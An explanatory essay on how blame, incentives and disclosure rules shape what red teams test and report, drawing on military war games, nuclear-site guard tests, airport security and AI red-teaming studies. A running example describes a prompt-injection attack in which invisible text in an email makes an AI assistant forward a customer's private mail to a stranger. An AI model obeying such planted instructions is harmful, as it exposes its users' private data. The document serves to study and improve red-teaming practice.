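# Organisational incentives and disclosure norms in red-teaming

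## What a red-team exercise is and where its findings go

A red team is a group of people who attack or challenge a system, plan or organisation to reveal its weaknesses. Armed forces use red teams to test war plans, companies use them to test computer networks, and AI laboratories use them to learn what makes a model misbehave before outsiders do. The host is the organisation that owns the system or plan, whether or not it commissioned the test. A finding is a weakness that the red team has demonstrated and recorded. Several people handle each finding before it can lead to a repair, and more handle it before it can reach the public. Any of them can narrow it, tone it down or set it aside.

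### Attacking a system, challenging a plan

The term "red teaming" covers two different activities, which Micah Zenko calls "vulnerability probe" and "decision-support" red teaming in *Five Red Team Insights for Leaders and Practitioners*.

In a vulnerability probe, the red team plays the attacker. The security glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, describes a red team as a group authorised to imitate an adversary to show what a successful attack would do and which defences hold. From the early 1970s, for example, a US Navy programme searched for ways the Soviet Union might threaten American missile submarines. Decision-support red teaming tests an organisation's reasoning. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2021) describes a red team's job as rigorously criticising the organisation's plans and assumptions. A commission under Donald Rumsfeld did this in 1998, when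 its members read the same data as the US intelligence agencies and came to different conclusions about the missile threat. Both American cases appear in the Defense Science Board's *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003), a review by a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense.

A probe shows whether the team could get in, while a challenge to a plan produces an argument, which the host can reject without anything visibly failing. Zenko found senior leaders far more willing to let a red team examine their operations than the assumptions behind them, though his evidence comes from conversations at talks and interviews, not a survey. The UK Ministry of Defence also encourages staff to use red-team techniques daily, since formal teams take time to assemble. This may well improve a plan, but it does not necessarily produce a finding that someone could later disclose.

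### From war games to AI models

The "red" in "red team" comes from a tabletop war game that Prussian officers played in the early 19th century, with blue pieces for their own forces and red for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation, a think tank, used red for the Soviet Union in simulations for the US government. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces this history and dates red-teaming's move into computing to the 1980s, at the US National Security Agency.

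The practice, if not the name, is older than that. In July 1971 the US Defense Intelligence Agency let teams from the wider intelligence community attack one of its computer systems, which it had already tested extensively in-house. By the end of the tests in August 1972, the attackers controlled the system from a remote terminal. According to Multicians, a history site for the Multics operating system, the agency never certified the system to handle the mixed levels of secrecy it had wanted.

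AI laboratories adopted the method much later, but quickly. Less than a year after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise yet. An AI red team typically sends a model inputs that might draw out harmful, false or insecure behaviour, and records which ones succeed. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes the aim as covering the system's whole "harm surface", meaning all the ways it could do damage. Red-teaming therefore differs from measuring how capable a model is. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government testers, separates the two in its guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), and reserves the term "red-team testing" for adversarial probing.

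Others use the term "red-teaming" more loosely. *Exploring red teaming to identify new and emerging risks* (Hicks, Guest and colleagues, 2023) reported from a workshop for UK policymakers that the AI community had no shared norms on whom to involve in a red-team exercise or how to share its findings.

### One finding in six steps

Suppose a company is about to release an AI assistant that reads and answers a customer's email. A tester discovers that a line of invisible text in an incoming message can make the assistant forward the customer's private mail to a stranger. This is a real type of attack, which security researchers call prompt injection.

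Before the test, the host and red team agree on its scope and rules of engagement, which cover what the team may attack, how, when and with whose knowledge. In this case, the manager of the email product sets the scope. He has promised a launch date, and every extra week of testing threatens it. If he limits the exercise to what customers type and leaves out incoming mail, the team will miss the flaw, even though nobody has concealed it.

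Even the wording of the instructions can have this effect. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 published exercises and methods, whose instructions ranged from an open invitation to make the AI behave badly to a single named risk with its own list of subcategories. They then rewrote the instructions from five real exercises for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, giving 45 versions. One language model used each version to produce 100 attacks on each of five target models, 22,500 in all. Very broad and very specific instructions drew out more harmful behaviour than those in between. Worked examples were associated with more successful attacks, and explicit definitions of harm with fewer. Whoever drafts the instructions therefore partly determines the result, though the size of the effect may not carry over to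 human attackers.

In computer security, hosts and testers normally agree on such terms formally. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, compared that field's literature with 99 papers on AI red-teaming and found that none of the AI papers described the preparatory stage. Laboratories may still agree on rules without writing papers about them.

The tester has the most discretion during the test itself. AI models do not respond identically each time, so when an attack works once, she has to choose between repeating it fifty times and trying something new. Testers had between thirty minutes and two weeks in the exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed. She loses credibility if she reports a weakness that nobody can reproduce, and she may also lose her legal protection if she breaks the rules of engagement to prove her point.

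The head of the red team can report that hidden text made the assistant leak private mail in 14 of 50 attempts, or that the assistant "may occasionally follow unexpected instructions". Both statements are true, but only the first is likely to delay a launch. They differ in candour, the degree to which a red team looks where weaknesses are likely and reports what it finds without softening it. He may lose colleagues' goodwill or the next contract if he is blunt, and his reputation if he softens the finding and criminals discover the same trick. Sinha and colleagues describe a division of labour from computer security in which the red team demonstrates the weakness and argues fairly for its seriousness, and the host works with the team on the remedy.

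The report then goes to an executive, who decides whether to repair the weakness, reduce its effect, or knowingly accept it. Acceptance can be reasonable. Majumdar and colleagues hold that an organisation need not address every risk its red team identifies, as long as it knows about them. A delay costs revenue, but a written warning means the executive can no longer plead ignorance if customers come to harm.

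Reports can also go unused at this point. In a US missile-defence programme that began in the early 1990s, small groups of young officers and engineers without access to classified information built cheap devices for defeating the defences, and several of the devices worked in flight tests. The Defense Science Board could not tell whether this work had much influence on the missile-defence programme.

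The engineers carry out the remedial action. Their lead decides what to change, which takes time from other work and may mean giving up features that customers like. In ordinary software, a small change to the code often fixes a vulnerability, but Sinha and colleagues point out that many well-known weaknesses of AI models have no known fix. For over a decade, researchers have studied doctored images that fool image classifiers, with little progress on a defence. Sinha and colleagues advise treating such a weakness as a class and each attack as one instance of it. The engineers in the example could block the tester's exact wording in an afternoon, but that would leave the rest of the class untouched. Requiring the customer's approval before the assistant forwards anything would reduce the damage from the whole class, but would make the assistant less convenient to use. A retest, which checks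 whether a repair works, would show which of the two they had done, and could embarrass a lead who had declared the job finished.

The last step is publication, which the company's lawyers and head of communications usually have the final say over. Publishing can lose the company customers and expose it to lawsuits. A common compromise is coordinated disclosure, in which the tester tells the company first and publishes after a repair or an agreed deadline. The deadline is harder to set for a weakness that has no full repair, and Sinha and colleagues expect such cases to need longer timelines and involve more parties. The published version may also be redacted, meaning that passages are removed before the report goes to a wider audience. If a government is involved, some of the content may be classified, meaning that the government has formally restricted it to people with security clearance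 because its release could damage national security.

### Four kinds of tester

The path a finding takes depends on who found the flaw. Internal teams know the system and can usually see far more of it than an outsider, but the organisation they criticise pays and promotes them, and they tend to inherit its priorities. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) draws on earlier research to report that developers care about alignment and reproducible results and policy staff about regulation and reputation, while tests rarely cover some harms that matter to users, such as misgendering. The Navy's submarine programme dealt with the problem of dependence by having its red team report to a senior official outside the submarines' management who could order corrections.

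Outside red-teamers work under contract. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI laboratories, they may offer its member firms confirmation of safety claims, independent methods and additional expertise. They have less reason than employees to fear the product manager, but more reason to worry about losing the contract, which also governs what they may publish.

Uninvited researchers test systems they can reach as customers or members of the public. They are not strictly a red team, because nobody assigned them the task, but they still produce findings. They owe the host nothing and gain professionally from publishing, which encourages candour but can also encourage them to dramatise their findings. They also bear the risks personally. According to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, AI companies often block such research through their terms of service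 or suspend the accounts of people who report flaws. A safe harbour is a promise not to punish or sue people who test and report in good faith within stated rules.

Government testers are the newest group in AI. The main one in the United States is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, founded in November 2024, connects the American testers with counterparts from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore and the United Kingdom.

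A government tester that relies on a company's cooperation can lose early access to the next model if it publishes something unwelcome, but a tester with legal powers has less to fear. Draft EU rules, on which the advocacy group Future of Life Institute (2026) commented in April, would let the European Commission examine a model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned), its hosting infrastructure and anything else the developer's own staff can reach. Both kinds of tester answer to ministers, who have industrial and diplomatic interests.

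### Four audiences

Saying that a company disclosed a flaw is incomplete without saying to whom, because different audiences need different information. The team responsible for the system needs the exact attack to repair the flaw. Senior management needs to know how serious the flaw is and the consequences of a delay. A regulator or another part of government needs enough detail to judge whether the host's decision was acceptable and whether other companies have the same problem. The public, including the customers whose mail is at stake, needs to know whether the product is safe to use but doesn't need instructions for the attack.

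Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* proposes similar tiers of disclosure. Developers would receive detailed findings, trusted bodies such as governments would receive sensitive material under controls, and the public would receive a version that leaves out whatever would help an attacker. The scheme treats the developer as a single reader, but within a company a finding can reach the engineers without reaching the executives who approve the launch.

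Other companies can miss a finding too. Sinha and colleagues describe how researchers found a way to extract training data from a language model and told OpenAI, which fixed the flaw. Google later released models with the same flaw.

The Defense Science Board warned that a red team that leaks its findings to outsiders loses the confidence of the decision-makers it serves, who may then stop listening or stop commissioning tests. The Canadian guidance instead calls for as much transparency as safety allows, because people cannot rely on results they have no means of assessing. Government testers have not agreed on what to share, which UK AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, lists as an open question in its account of a discussion among evaluators.

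How much customers ever learn about the email flaw therefore depends on three further questions. Does the prospect of blame make people less candid about what they test and write down? Does a host earn trust by being open about its repairs, or does it only draw attention to the fact that something was broken? When a company or a government invokes secrecy, what does the law allow it to withhold?

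## How fear of blame changes what is tested and reported

A finding usually reflects badly on someone. If a tester shows that an email assistant leaks private mail, people will ask who designed it, who set the launch date and who approved the release. The people who made those decisions often have some control over the test. They can narrow its scope, schedule it too late to change the product, warn the defenders or stop it partway. Afterwards they can soften the report or keep it from senior management.

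Few people write down that fear of blame changed what they tested or reported. Most of the evidence comes from interviews and official inquiries, which can establish what someone did more easily than why.

### Red-teamers' accounts from China

The fullest account from AI companies is *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025). It draws on interviews with 17 people in China who red-team generative AI or work closely with those who do, including company employees, contractors and university researchers. The researchers recruited the first participants online, then asked them to suggest others. After two trial interviews, the remaining 15 averaged 46 minutes. Two researchers began the analysis by separately reading five to ten transcripts and labelling passages with short descriptions (codes), without a fixed list. The team discussed disagreements until it reached a consensus, and grouped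 the resulting 266 codes into 31 categories, from which it drew three "organisational dynamics".

The first is resistance, in which an organisation refuses to make the changes that a finding calls for. The second is inertia, in which a red team finds little because its surroundings discourage it from looking hard. The paper calls the third "mediocracy", meaning that the organisation fixes only the worst problems, often doing just enough to satisfy a regulator.

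One contractor, identified as P8, described meeting resistance while testing weather-prediction software. His team fed the system invented weather disasters and found a back door that let the team pause the system's sensors. Leadership at first liked the fake disasters enough to consider using them to promote the product on social media. Later, P8 said, they were furious and ordered the team to halt the attacks because they wanted the "blue team", the defenders, to win. The red team then disabled the features that its attacks required. According to P8, the defenders had no way to fix the flaw. Ren and colleagues describe the angry people as leadership in one passage and clients in another, so it is unclear whether the pressure came from P8's employer or its customer.

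Another contractor, P7, said that on the fifth day of a test his boss hinted that the red team should let the defenders win, to avoid trouble later. Red-teamers were often poorly placed to object. On one government project, six junior red-teamers faced seventeen senior engineers, and one participant's whole team was four part-time interns.

Testing can become narrower without any such order. P5, a university researcher, said that red-teamers who know how their colleagues trained a model tend to look for faults along the same lines and become less creative. P13, an outside expert on a government project, recalled a manager telling the team to avoid any attack already documented online, on the grounds that the engineers would have fixed it. That instruction kept the team from retesting the weaknesses that outsiders were most likely to know about.

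These accounts are suggestive. The participants were 26 years old on average, more than half had under a year's experience of red-teaming, and several worked at universities, where they had no product launch to protect. The paper doesn't give the managers' side of P8's story, and they may have had other reasons for stopping the attacks. Seventeen interviews can show that such pressure exists, but not how common it is or how much of it comes from fear of blame rather than ordinary concern about delays.

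### Narrow scopes and late tests

In Ren and colleagues' study, eleven participants described red-teaming that began after developers had built the software, and four described tests just before release. A basic design flaw found at that stage requires expensive rework and implies that someone made a poor decision months earlier. P11, who tested a virtual try-on app for clothes and make-up, said colleagues joked that the product director and the red team were always on opposing sides. Ren and colleagues recommend starting earlier, partly because developers are more open to criticism of a design they are still changing.

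Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues found that members of the public who joined red-teaming events could evaluate only systems that companies had already built and had no say in those still under development. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, a joint report by the research institute Data & Society and the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, draws on 26 interviews and observations of three public events. One practitioner, whom the researchers call Will, complained that much AI "red-teaming" consisted of routine checks that developers should have made before release.

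Singh and colleagues also argue that prompting a finished model does not examine the organisation that built it. Another of their interviewees, Ryan, wanted to ask who had helped make a model, what safeguards surrounded it and what it would connect to. The answers can be traced to a particular manager's decision more directly than a list of bad outputs can. A host therefore has a reason to leave out these questions, although it may simply lack the time for them.

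Regulation can narrow the scope of testing too. P13 received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms, compiled by government agencies and firms that monitor online content, and wrote prompts to see whether the system would reproduce those terms. P10, who tested a social media company's comment-writing bot, worked in a team of four that divided up a keyword list and discussed nothing beyond it. P3, an engineer at an e-commerce company, said that her firm did not want to be the least compliant on AI safety, but "we'll aim to be the second least". She reasoned that regulators would punish only the worst offender. A team that works through an official list can show that it did its job even if the product later harms someone in a way the list did not cover.

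The evidence that the choice of scope changes the result is stronger. In the experiment on red-teaming instructions described earlier, Feffer and colleagues also compared three broad areas of harm (physical, psychological and loss of autonomy). Changing the area changed the odds of a successful attack by a factor of about 1.24 on average, nearly as much as changing the target model, which changed them by about 1.31. One large model, GLM-5.2, gave harmful answers to 13.9 per cent of attacks when the instructions named physical harm in general, but to 5.3 per cent when they specified how to make the poison ricin. A host that wanted a reassuring result could ask testers to concentrate on a danger that its model already refuses to help with.

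This part of the evidence is causal, because the researchers assigned the area of harm and the level of detail and held the attacker constant. It doesn't show that any manager chooses a scope to avoid blame, and the AI attackers did not answer to a manager. Feffer and colleagues recommend that organisations disclose their instructions with their results, because a success rate means little without the instructions.

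### Guards who saw the test in advance

Defenders who know in advance what a test will involve can make it useless without changing its scope. This happened at the Y-12 National Security Complex in Tennessee, which makes nuclear weapon components and stores enriched uranium. On 26 June 2003, its guards faced four mock attacks intended to supply realistic data for the site's security plan. Computer simulations had predicted that the guards would decisively lose two of them. The site manager became suspicious when they won all four.

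*Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004), by the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General, describes the inquiry that followed. It found that two participating guards had watched simulations of all four attacks the day before. Both denied that this had affected their actions or their instructions to others. The inspectors viewed the simulations and concluded that certain early events would reveal which attack was under way. They called the results "tainted" and advised against relying on them.

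The inspectors also interviewed more than 30 current and former guards and supervisors. Several alleged that managers had been leaking test details since the mid-1980s, including which building and wall the attackers would target and whether they would stage a diversion. Some described guards disabling the laser equipment that registered simulated gunshots, by reversing the batteries or smearing the sensors with mud or Vaseline. Others said managers had swapped in their best-prepared guards or held extra guards in reserve.

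The inspectors found the witnesses credible but had no documents to support or refute the claims about leaks. Two accused employees of the guard contractor, Wackenhut, denied passing on test details. They said training focused on the site's weakest points, which the tests also targeted, so a colleague might mistake ordinary preparation for a leak. The accusations about reserves and equipment had more support. A Wackenhut official had acknowledged using stand-by guards in the past, and one of the two employees said he knew of tampering years earlier, which had led to corrective action.

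Wackenhut had a financial interest in the outcome of the tests because its fee depended partly on how well it protected the site. Its staff also helped plan them. The inspector general recommended reviewing that arrangement and adding safeguards against leaks.

A similar problem arose at Y-12 in 2012, during an inspection that followed a July break-in at the site. An inspector riding in a guard supervisor's patrol vehicle found a written test that guards were due to take the next day. According to the inspector general's *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials* (2012), the test and its answers had already reached numerous captains, lieutenants and officers. A contractor's staff had received the questions to check them for accuracy because federal officials at the site did not review them. One officer emailed the questions to shift captains and warned them not to leave copies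 "lying around".

The guards' supervisors said they thought the document was a training aid. The inspector general had no direct evidence that they intended to cheat but doubted their testimony because the document was clearly marked as a test. The two inquiries established that defenders saw test material in advance but not why, though guards whose employer could lose money or face criticism over a poor result had an obvious motive.

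### A war game with a scripted ending

Millennium Challenge 2002 is probably the best-known case of a host overruling its red team. According to the U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report*, the exercise was meant to assess a concept called "rapid decisive operations" using live and simulated forces. It cost $250 million. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, led the 90 people playing a hostile state, Red, against 350 playing the US side, Blue.

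*Millennium Challenge* (Zenko, 2015) reconstructs the exercise from official documents and interviews with most of the senior officials. Van Riper struck first, with missiles and speedboats full of explosives, and sank 19 simulated ships, including an aircraft carrier, in perhaps ten minutes. General Buck Kernan, the head of Joint Forces Command, ordered the controllers to refloat them. He had live troops waiting to make a landing, which they could do only within a 36-hour window.

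Van Riper wrote his own account days before the exercise ended, in a classified report, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002). He described how the controllers reduced the official damage to four ships destroyed, none of them a major warship, and the reason he quotes is that Blue needed a minimum number of ships to continue. A retired naval officer with 30 years' experience had assessed the same missile hits and found far heavier losses. When it emerged that a fault in the simulation had stopped Blue from shooting down missiles launched from aircraft, the officer removed all hits by those missiles, which saved only one more ship.

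Red's freedom shrank further. New rules for the night shift allowed Blue, but not Red, to start a fight. From 29 July, the exercise director bypassed Van Riper and sent instructions straight to his chief of staff. Messages quoted in the report show controllers telling Red's air-defence units to switch on their radars so that Blue could find and strike them. When Blue's planners concluded that they lacked the forces to take four islands, the controllers had Red script a surrender on two of them. Blue also could not find Red's fictional commander, so the controllers scripted his whereabouts each day until his planned death on 9 August.

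Van Riper was an interested party, but the command itself acknowledged in its final report, quoted by Zenko, that "the end state was scripted" and that this "ensured a blue team operational victory".

Participants dispute the reason for the scripting. Van Riper called the exercise a sham designed to prove what its organisers wanted to prove, while senior officers denied rigging it. In the Department of Defense press briefing *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002), Kernan said that the experiment had limited time and that operations elsewhere restricted when troops and equipment were available. The opposing force could think freely but was "not unconstrained".

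Kernan's explanation is a good reason for refloating the ships, since thousands of people would otherwise have had little to do, but a weaker defence of treating the later battles as evidence that the concepts worked. He had also promised beforehand that Red would have free play and could win, wording he later regretted. Still, Kernan told reporters that only two of the four main ideas were ready to go forward. He held back "effects-based operations" and "operational net assessment", both of which Van Riper had criticised. The command may have been persuaded by some of the criticism or have reached the same view on its own.

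Nothing in these documents shows that Kernan or the controllers feared blame for Blue's defeat. Congress had required an exercise with live forces, the timetable was tight, and the Pentagon was already committed to the ideas under test. Those pressures could have led to the same decisions without any fear of blame.

### Findings that senior managers never hear

Van Riper gave six copies of his 2002 report to senior leaders at the command and, according to Zenko, never received any feedback. His complaint went back to the previous year's exercise, when controllers told him that Blue had destroyed all 21 of his deeply buried missiles, although Blue's commander never knew where they were. The command then reported to Congress that the exercise had supported its concepts, which Van Riper said was untrue. The National Security Archive (2024), a research group that campaigns for the release of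 government records, requested Van Riper's report in 2013 and waited eleven years for a partial release.

In the years before September 2001, a US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) red team worked undercover, trying to get weapons and mock bombs past airport security. Bogdan Dzakovic, one of its leaders, told the 9/11 Commission in 2003 that the team had succeeded with alarming ease. He alleged that the agency told the team not to write up some findings and not to retest airports where it had found especially serious weaknesses. He also said that the agency began warning airports of tests that were supposed to be secret.

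Dzakovic had filed a complaint with the Office of Special Counsel, which handles disclosures by federal whistleblowers. The Transportation Department's inspector general investigated and did not substantiate his claim that the FAA had deliberately suppressed the red team's findings. It did conclude that the agency had grossly mismanaged the red-team programme and so created a substantial and specific danger to public safety. Neither conclusion shows that better use of the findings would have prevented the attacks.

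A report may also fail to reach the top because no one wants to deliver it. Zenko found that senior leaders sincerely expect someone to warn them of a serious problem in time, but almost no employee will criticise internal processes in front of the boss. Junior staff often told him they wished they could red-team their own organisations, but when he followed up, none reported having done so. If his impressions are right, executives can mistake silence that is partly due to fear for a sign that nothing is wrong.

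### Why better teams can record more errors

If blame discourages people from reporting, a low number of findings may be a bad sign. The best-known evidence comes from hospitals. In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), Amy Edmondson studied errors in giving drugs to patients in eight units at two hospitals. She compared the errors that investigators and staff detected with survey results on how well each unit worked together and how its nurse manager led it.

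Units with better relationships and more supportive managers had higher rates of detected errors, although Edmondson had expected well-run units to make fewer errors. A second researcher, who did not know the error rates or the survey results, then observed the units and interviewed their staff. He found that people in some units discussed mistakes openly, while in others they feared punishment and kept quiet. The more open units tended to have more detected errors. Edmondson concluded that the units probably differed in their willingness to reveal errors as well as in how many they made.

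The difficulty is easy to express as a formula:

recorded errors = errors made × share of errors detected and recorded

If one unit makes 100 errors and records 60 per cent of them, while another makes 150 and records 20 per cent, the first will show 60 errors and the second 30. The unit that made more errors will look twice as safe. In red-teaming, the number of findings also depends on how long the team searched, how skilled it was and what the host let it attack. A fall from 40 findings to 10 could mean either that the product has improved or that the team has learned which findings are unwelcome.

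Edmondson's study suggests a cause but can't establish it, because it covered only eight units, managers were not assigned to them at random, and the true number of errors was unknown. Some of the open units may have made more mistakes, perhaps because their patients needed more complicated treatment. The study shows that an error count can't measure safety by itself, not that a high count is a good sign.

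Hosts need an independent indication of what a test should find. Y-12's manager had computer simulations that predicted two defeats. Without that prediction, four victories would have looked like excellent security. An AI company could instead compare the findings of two teams that work separately, or check whether customers later report problems that its red team missed.

### Exaggeration and accountability

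Red-teamers also have reputations to protect. A dramatic finding can bring publicity or justify a larger budget, while a team that finds nothing may struggle to explain why it was needed. P8's team added entertaining details to its fake weather disasters. That was harmless in a test, but the same instinct could distort a report. Hosts sometimes encourage it by asking for novelty, as P13's manager did, when they would learn more if the team patiently repeated a known attack.

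Van Riper had long been sceptical of the military ideas under test in Millennium Challenge, and Zenko writes that his team set out to win outright to expose the ideas' shortcomings. Zenko also warns that popular accounts of the exercise rely mainly on Van Riper's version. A host can doubt its red team's conclusions without hiding anything, and it should be able to challenge the evidence as long as it records the original finding and its reasons for disagreeing.

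People also take more care when they know they will have to explain themselves, so removing all personal consequences would not solve the problem. In experiments reviewed by Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), participants tended to think more carefully and self-critically when they knew in advance that they would have to justify their judgements to someone whose opinion they did not know. When they knew that person's opinion, they often moved towards it. If they learned that they would have to justify a decision only after committing to it, they tended to defend it.

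These experiments can show cause and effect, but most took place in laboratories, where participants had far less to lose than employees do. They suggest that accountability is likely to work badly for a red-teamer who knows the boss wants the defenders to win, or for a manager who has already announced a launch date. It should work better if both know from the start that someone with no stake in the result will examine how they ran the test. Confidential reporting can also help by letting people disclose a problem without first confronting the person responsible for it.

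What people are penalised for also matters. The inspector general at Y-12 recommended that officials consider the leaked scenarios when deciding Wackenhut's fee. Cutting the fee for that reason would penalise the contractor for spoiling a test. But if the contractor also loses money whenever its guards lose a fair test, it still has a reason to find out in advance which wall the attackers will choose.

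## When an organisation gains by not finding out

A host that fears a bad result can decide not to hold the test, so it doesn't have to tamper with one. This makes sense from its own point of view if it expects to lose more from the repairs and blame that follow a finding than from leaving the weakness alone. A short calculation shows when that happens.

### What a finding costs the host

Suppose the company with the email assistant is considering a test for one serious weakness. The weakness exists with probability p and will cause expected harm H if nobody repairs it. For now, assume the company bears all of that harm itself, through lost customers and compensation. The repair costs F and the test costs c. A finding also brings blame B, which could include a lawsuit, a fine or reputational damage. Also assume that tests always find the weakness and repairs always work.

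If the company doesn't test, it expects to lose pH. If it does, it pays c whatever happens, plus F and B if the weakness exists, so it expects to lose c + p(F + B). Testing is cheaper only if

p(H − F − B) > c

Suppose, for illustration, that p = 0.3, H = 10, F = 3 and c = 0.5, with H, F and c in millions of dollars. With no blame, the company gains 0.3 × (10 − 3) − 0.5 = 1.6 by testing. If a finding brings blame worth 6, the company loses 0.2 by testing and does better not to test. It breaks even when blame is about 5.3, just over half the harm that the weakness would cause.

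If somebody pointed out the weakness, the company would still repair it, since 3 is less than 10. Blame discourages the company only from looking for the weakness. If the blame is a fine, which moves money from one party to another, society loses the whole 1.6 that the test would have saved.

Now suppose outsiders may find the weakness first, in which case the company pays a fine. If there is a 50% chance of a fine of 6, the expected fine for leaving the weakness in place is 3. Testing becomes worthwhile again, even with blame of 6, because the gain is 0.3 × (10 + 3 − 3 − 6) − 0.5 = 0.7.

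The person who decides whether to test may face quite different costs from the company. Suppose the manager of the email product bears only a fifth of the harm, because the rest falls on customers and other departments, but his budget pays for the whole repair. Even if he faced no blame, testing and repairing would leave him worse off by 0.8, since 0.3 × (2 − 3) − 0.5 = −0.8. If he were free to ignore the finding, he would, because the repair costs him 3 and saves him 2, and the 0.5 spent on the test would be wasted.

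So a rule that punishes managers only for weaknesses they knew about and failed to repair could backfire. It would force the manager to make repairs he would rather avoid, raising his loss from testing from 0.5 to 0.8. He could avoid both by not testing. Paying for tests and repairs from a central budget would work better. He would then gain 0.6 from a test if he faced no blame, although blame of more than 2 would deter him.

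The calculation is imprecise because hosts rarely know p and nobody can quantify embarrassment exactly. It shows that a sensible host might choose not to find out, but it doesn't show how many do.

### Why silence should look like bad news

In principle, customers could discipline such a company without a regulator's help by assuming the worst about any company that publishes nothing. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each worked out the logic in 1981, Grossman in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Milgrom in *Good News and Bad News*.

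Milgrom imagined a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product. He can hold some of them back but can't lie, perhaps because the buyer can check his claims or the law forbids false advertising. The buyer knows the salesman wants to sell as much as possible.

Suppose five companies have each tested a similar product and found expected harms of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Customers know these five figures but not which company has which. If all five keep quiet, customers will assume the average, 3. The companies with 1 and 2 look worse than they are, so they publish. The three silent companies now average 4, which gives the one with 3 a reason to publish as well. That raises the average of the remaining two to 4.5, so the company with 4 publishes. Customers can then work out that the last company's figure is 5, whether or not it publishes. Economists call this process unravelling.

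The argument assumes that companies can't publish false results, that publishing true ones costs them nothing, and that customers think carefully about why a company might be silent. It also assumes that customers know the company has something to disclose. Milgrom acknowledged that this last condition is demanding, because it means, in effect, that the buyer can check the salesman's claim to have reported everything he knows.

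He also considered a buyer who has time to take in only a few facts. The salesman can then report only the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one reported. A company could do much the same by publishing a two-page summary of a long red-team report. Sceptical readers would not overrate its product on average, but they would not learn which weaknesses the summary left out.

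### When nobody knows who tested

In practice, companies keep plenty of bad news to themselves. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, tried to explain why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price without changing the firm's future earnings. In his model, investors can't be sure that the manager has any news, so they can't tell a manager who is hiding something from one who has nothing to report.

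The example changes if there are five more companies that have never tested their products and can't prove that they haven't. Their expected harm averages 3. The tested companies with 1, 2 and 3 still publish, but outsiders can't tell the other two from the untested ones. The seven silent companies average (4 + 5 + 5 × 3) ÷ 7, or about 3.4. This makes the untested companies look slightly worse than they are and the companies with 4 and 5 look better than they are, so those two have no reason to publish.

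The same uncertainty affects red-teaming whenever an organisation can keep secret that a test took place. If an AI company publishes nothing about hidden text in emails, customers can't tell whether its red team found a problem, found nothing or never looked.

### How a duty to disclose can discourage testing

Requiring companies to publish whatever they find can make not testing more attractive. If customers expect companies to obey the rule, they will take silence to mean that a company hasn't tested. An untested company can then expect customers to assume a harm of 3 instead of 3.4.

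Suppose a company loses one unit of profit for each unit of harm its customers expect. The table shows how much more profit the company makes by testing than by remaining untested, before subtracting the cost of the test.

| Expected harm revealed by the test | Gain if disclosure is voluntary | Gain if disclosure is mandatory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.43 | 2 |
| 2 | 1.43 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | −1 |
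| 5 | 0 | −2 |
| Average | 0.86 | 0 |

If disclosure is voluntary, a company would pay up to 0.86 for a test because it can publish a good result and withhold a bad one. It would pay nothing under mandatory disclosure, where the good and bad results cancel out.

Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, found an even sharper contrast between voluntary and mandatory disclosure in a model where testing is free. If disclosure is voluntary, a seller has reason to test because it can hide a bad result. Buyers know this and assume that a silent seller is hiding something, so the seller ends up testing and disclosing. If disclosure is mandatory, the seller can choose not to test without arousing suspicion, because buyers take its silence to mean that it has no results.

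*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) models firms that must pay to test their products, which some can do more cheaply than others. Testing is still worth something to a firm that must disclose the results, because the firm can adjust its price to what it learns. But it is always worth less than under voluntary disclosure, so fewer firms test. Either rule may be better for customers. Mandatory disclosure reveals bad results that firms would otherwise hide, while voluntary disclosure leads to more testing and therefore more published good results. Polinsky and Shavell could not find a simple condition that determines which effect is larger.

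The result also depends on who pays for the harm. Under strict liability, a firm compensates its customers no matter how careful it was, so customers have no reason to worry about the risk and the two disclosure rules have the same effect. Under a negligence rule, a firm pays only if it took less care than the law requires. Firms in the model take exactly the required care and pay nothing, so a duty to disclose discourages testing just as it does when firms have no liability.

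In the model, a firm that discovers a risk can warn customers or change its price, but it can't make the product safer. That assumption makes the model a poor fit for red-teaming, because repair is the main reason to hire a red team. In the earlier calculation, the test was worth 1.6 to the company before anyone outside heard about it, so a duty to disclose would stop the test only if the company expected to lose more than that from disclosure. The duty is more likely to deter tests for weaknesses with no known repair, which are common in AI models, because finding one helps the company less and is just as embarrassing.

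### Findings that nobody writes down

These models divide companies into those that know about a weakness and those that don't. A company can also know about a weakness and avoid recording it.

American law gives companies a reason to do this. In a lawsuit, the other side can normally demand relevant documents. Attorney–client privilege exempts confidential communications made to obtain legal advice, and work-product protection exempts material that lawyers and their consultants prepare for expected litigation. Both can cover a security firm's work if a lawyer hires the firm for one of these purposes. Companies therefore often put a lawyer in charge of investigating a cyberattack.

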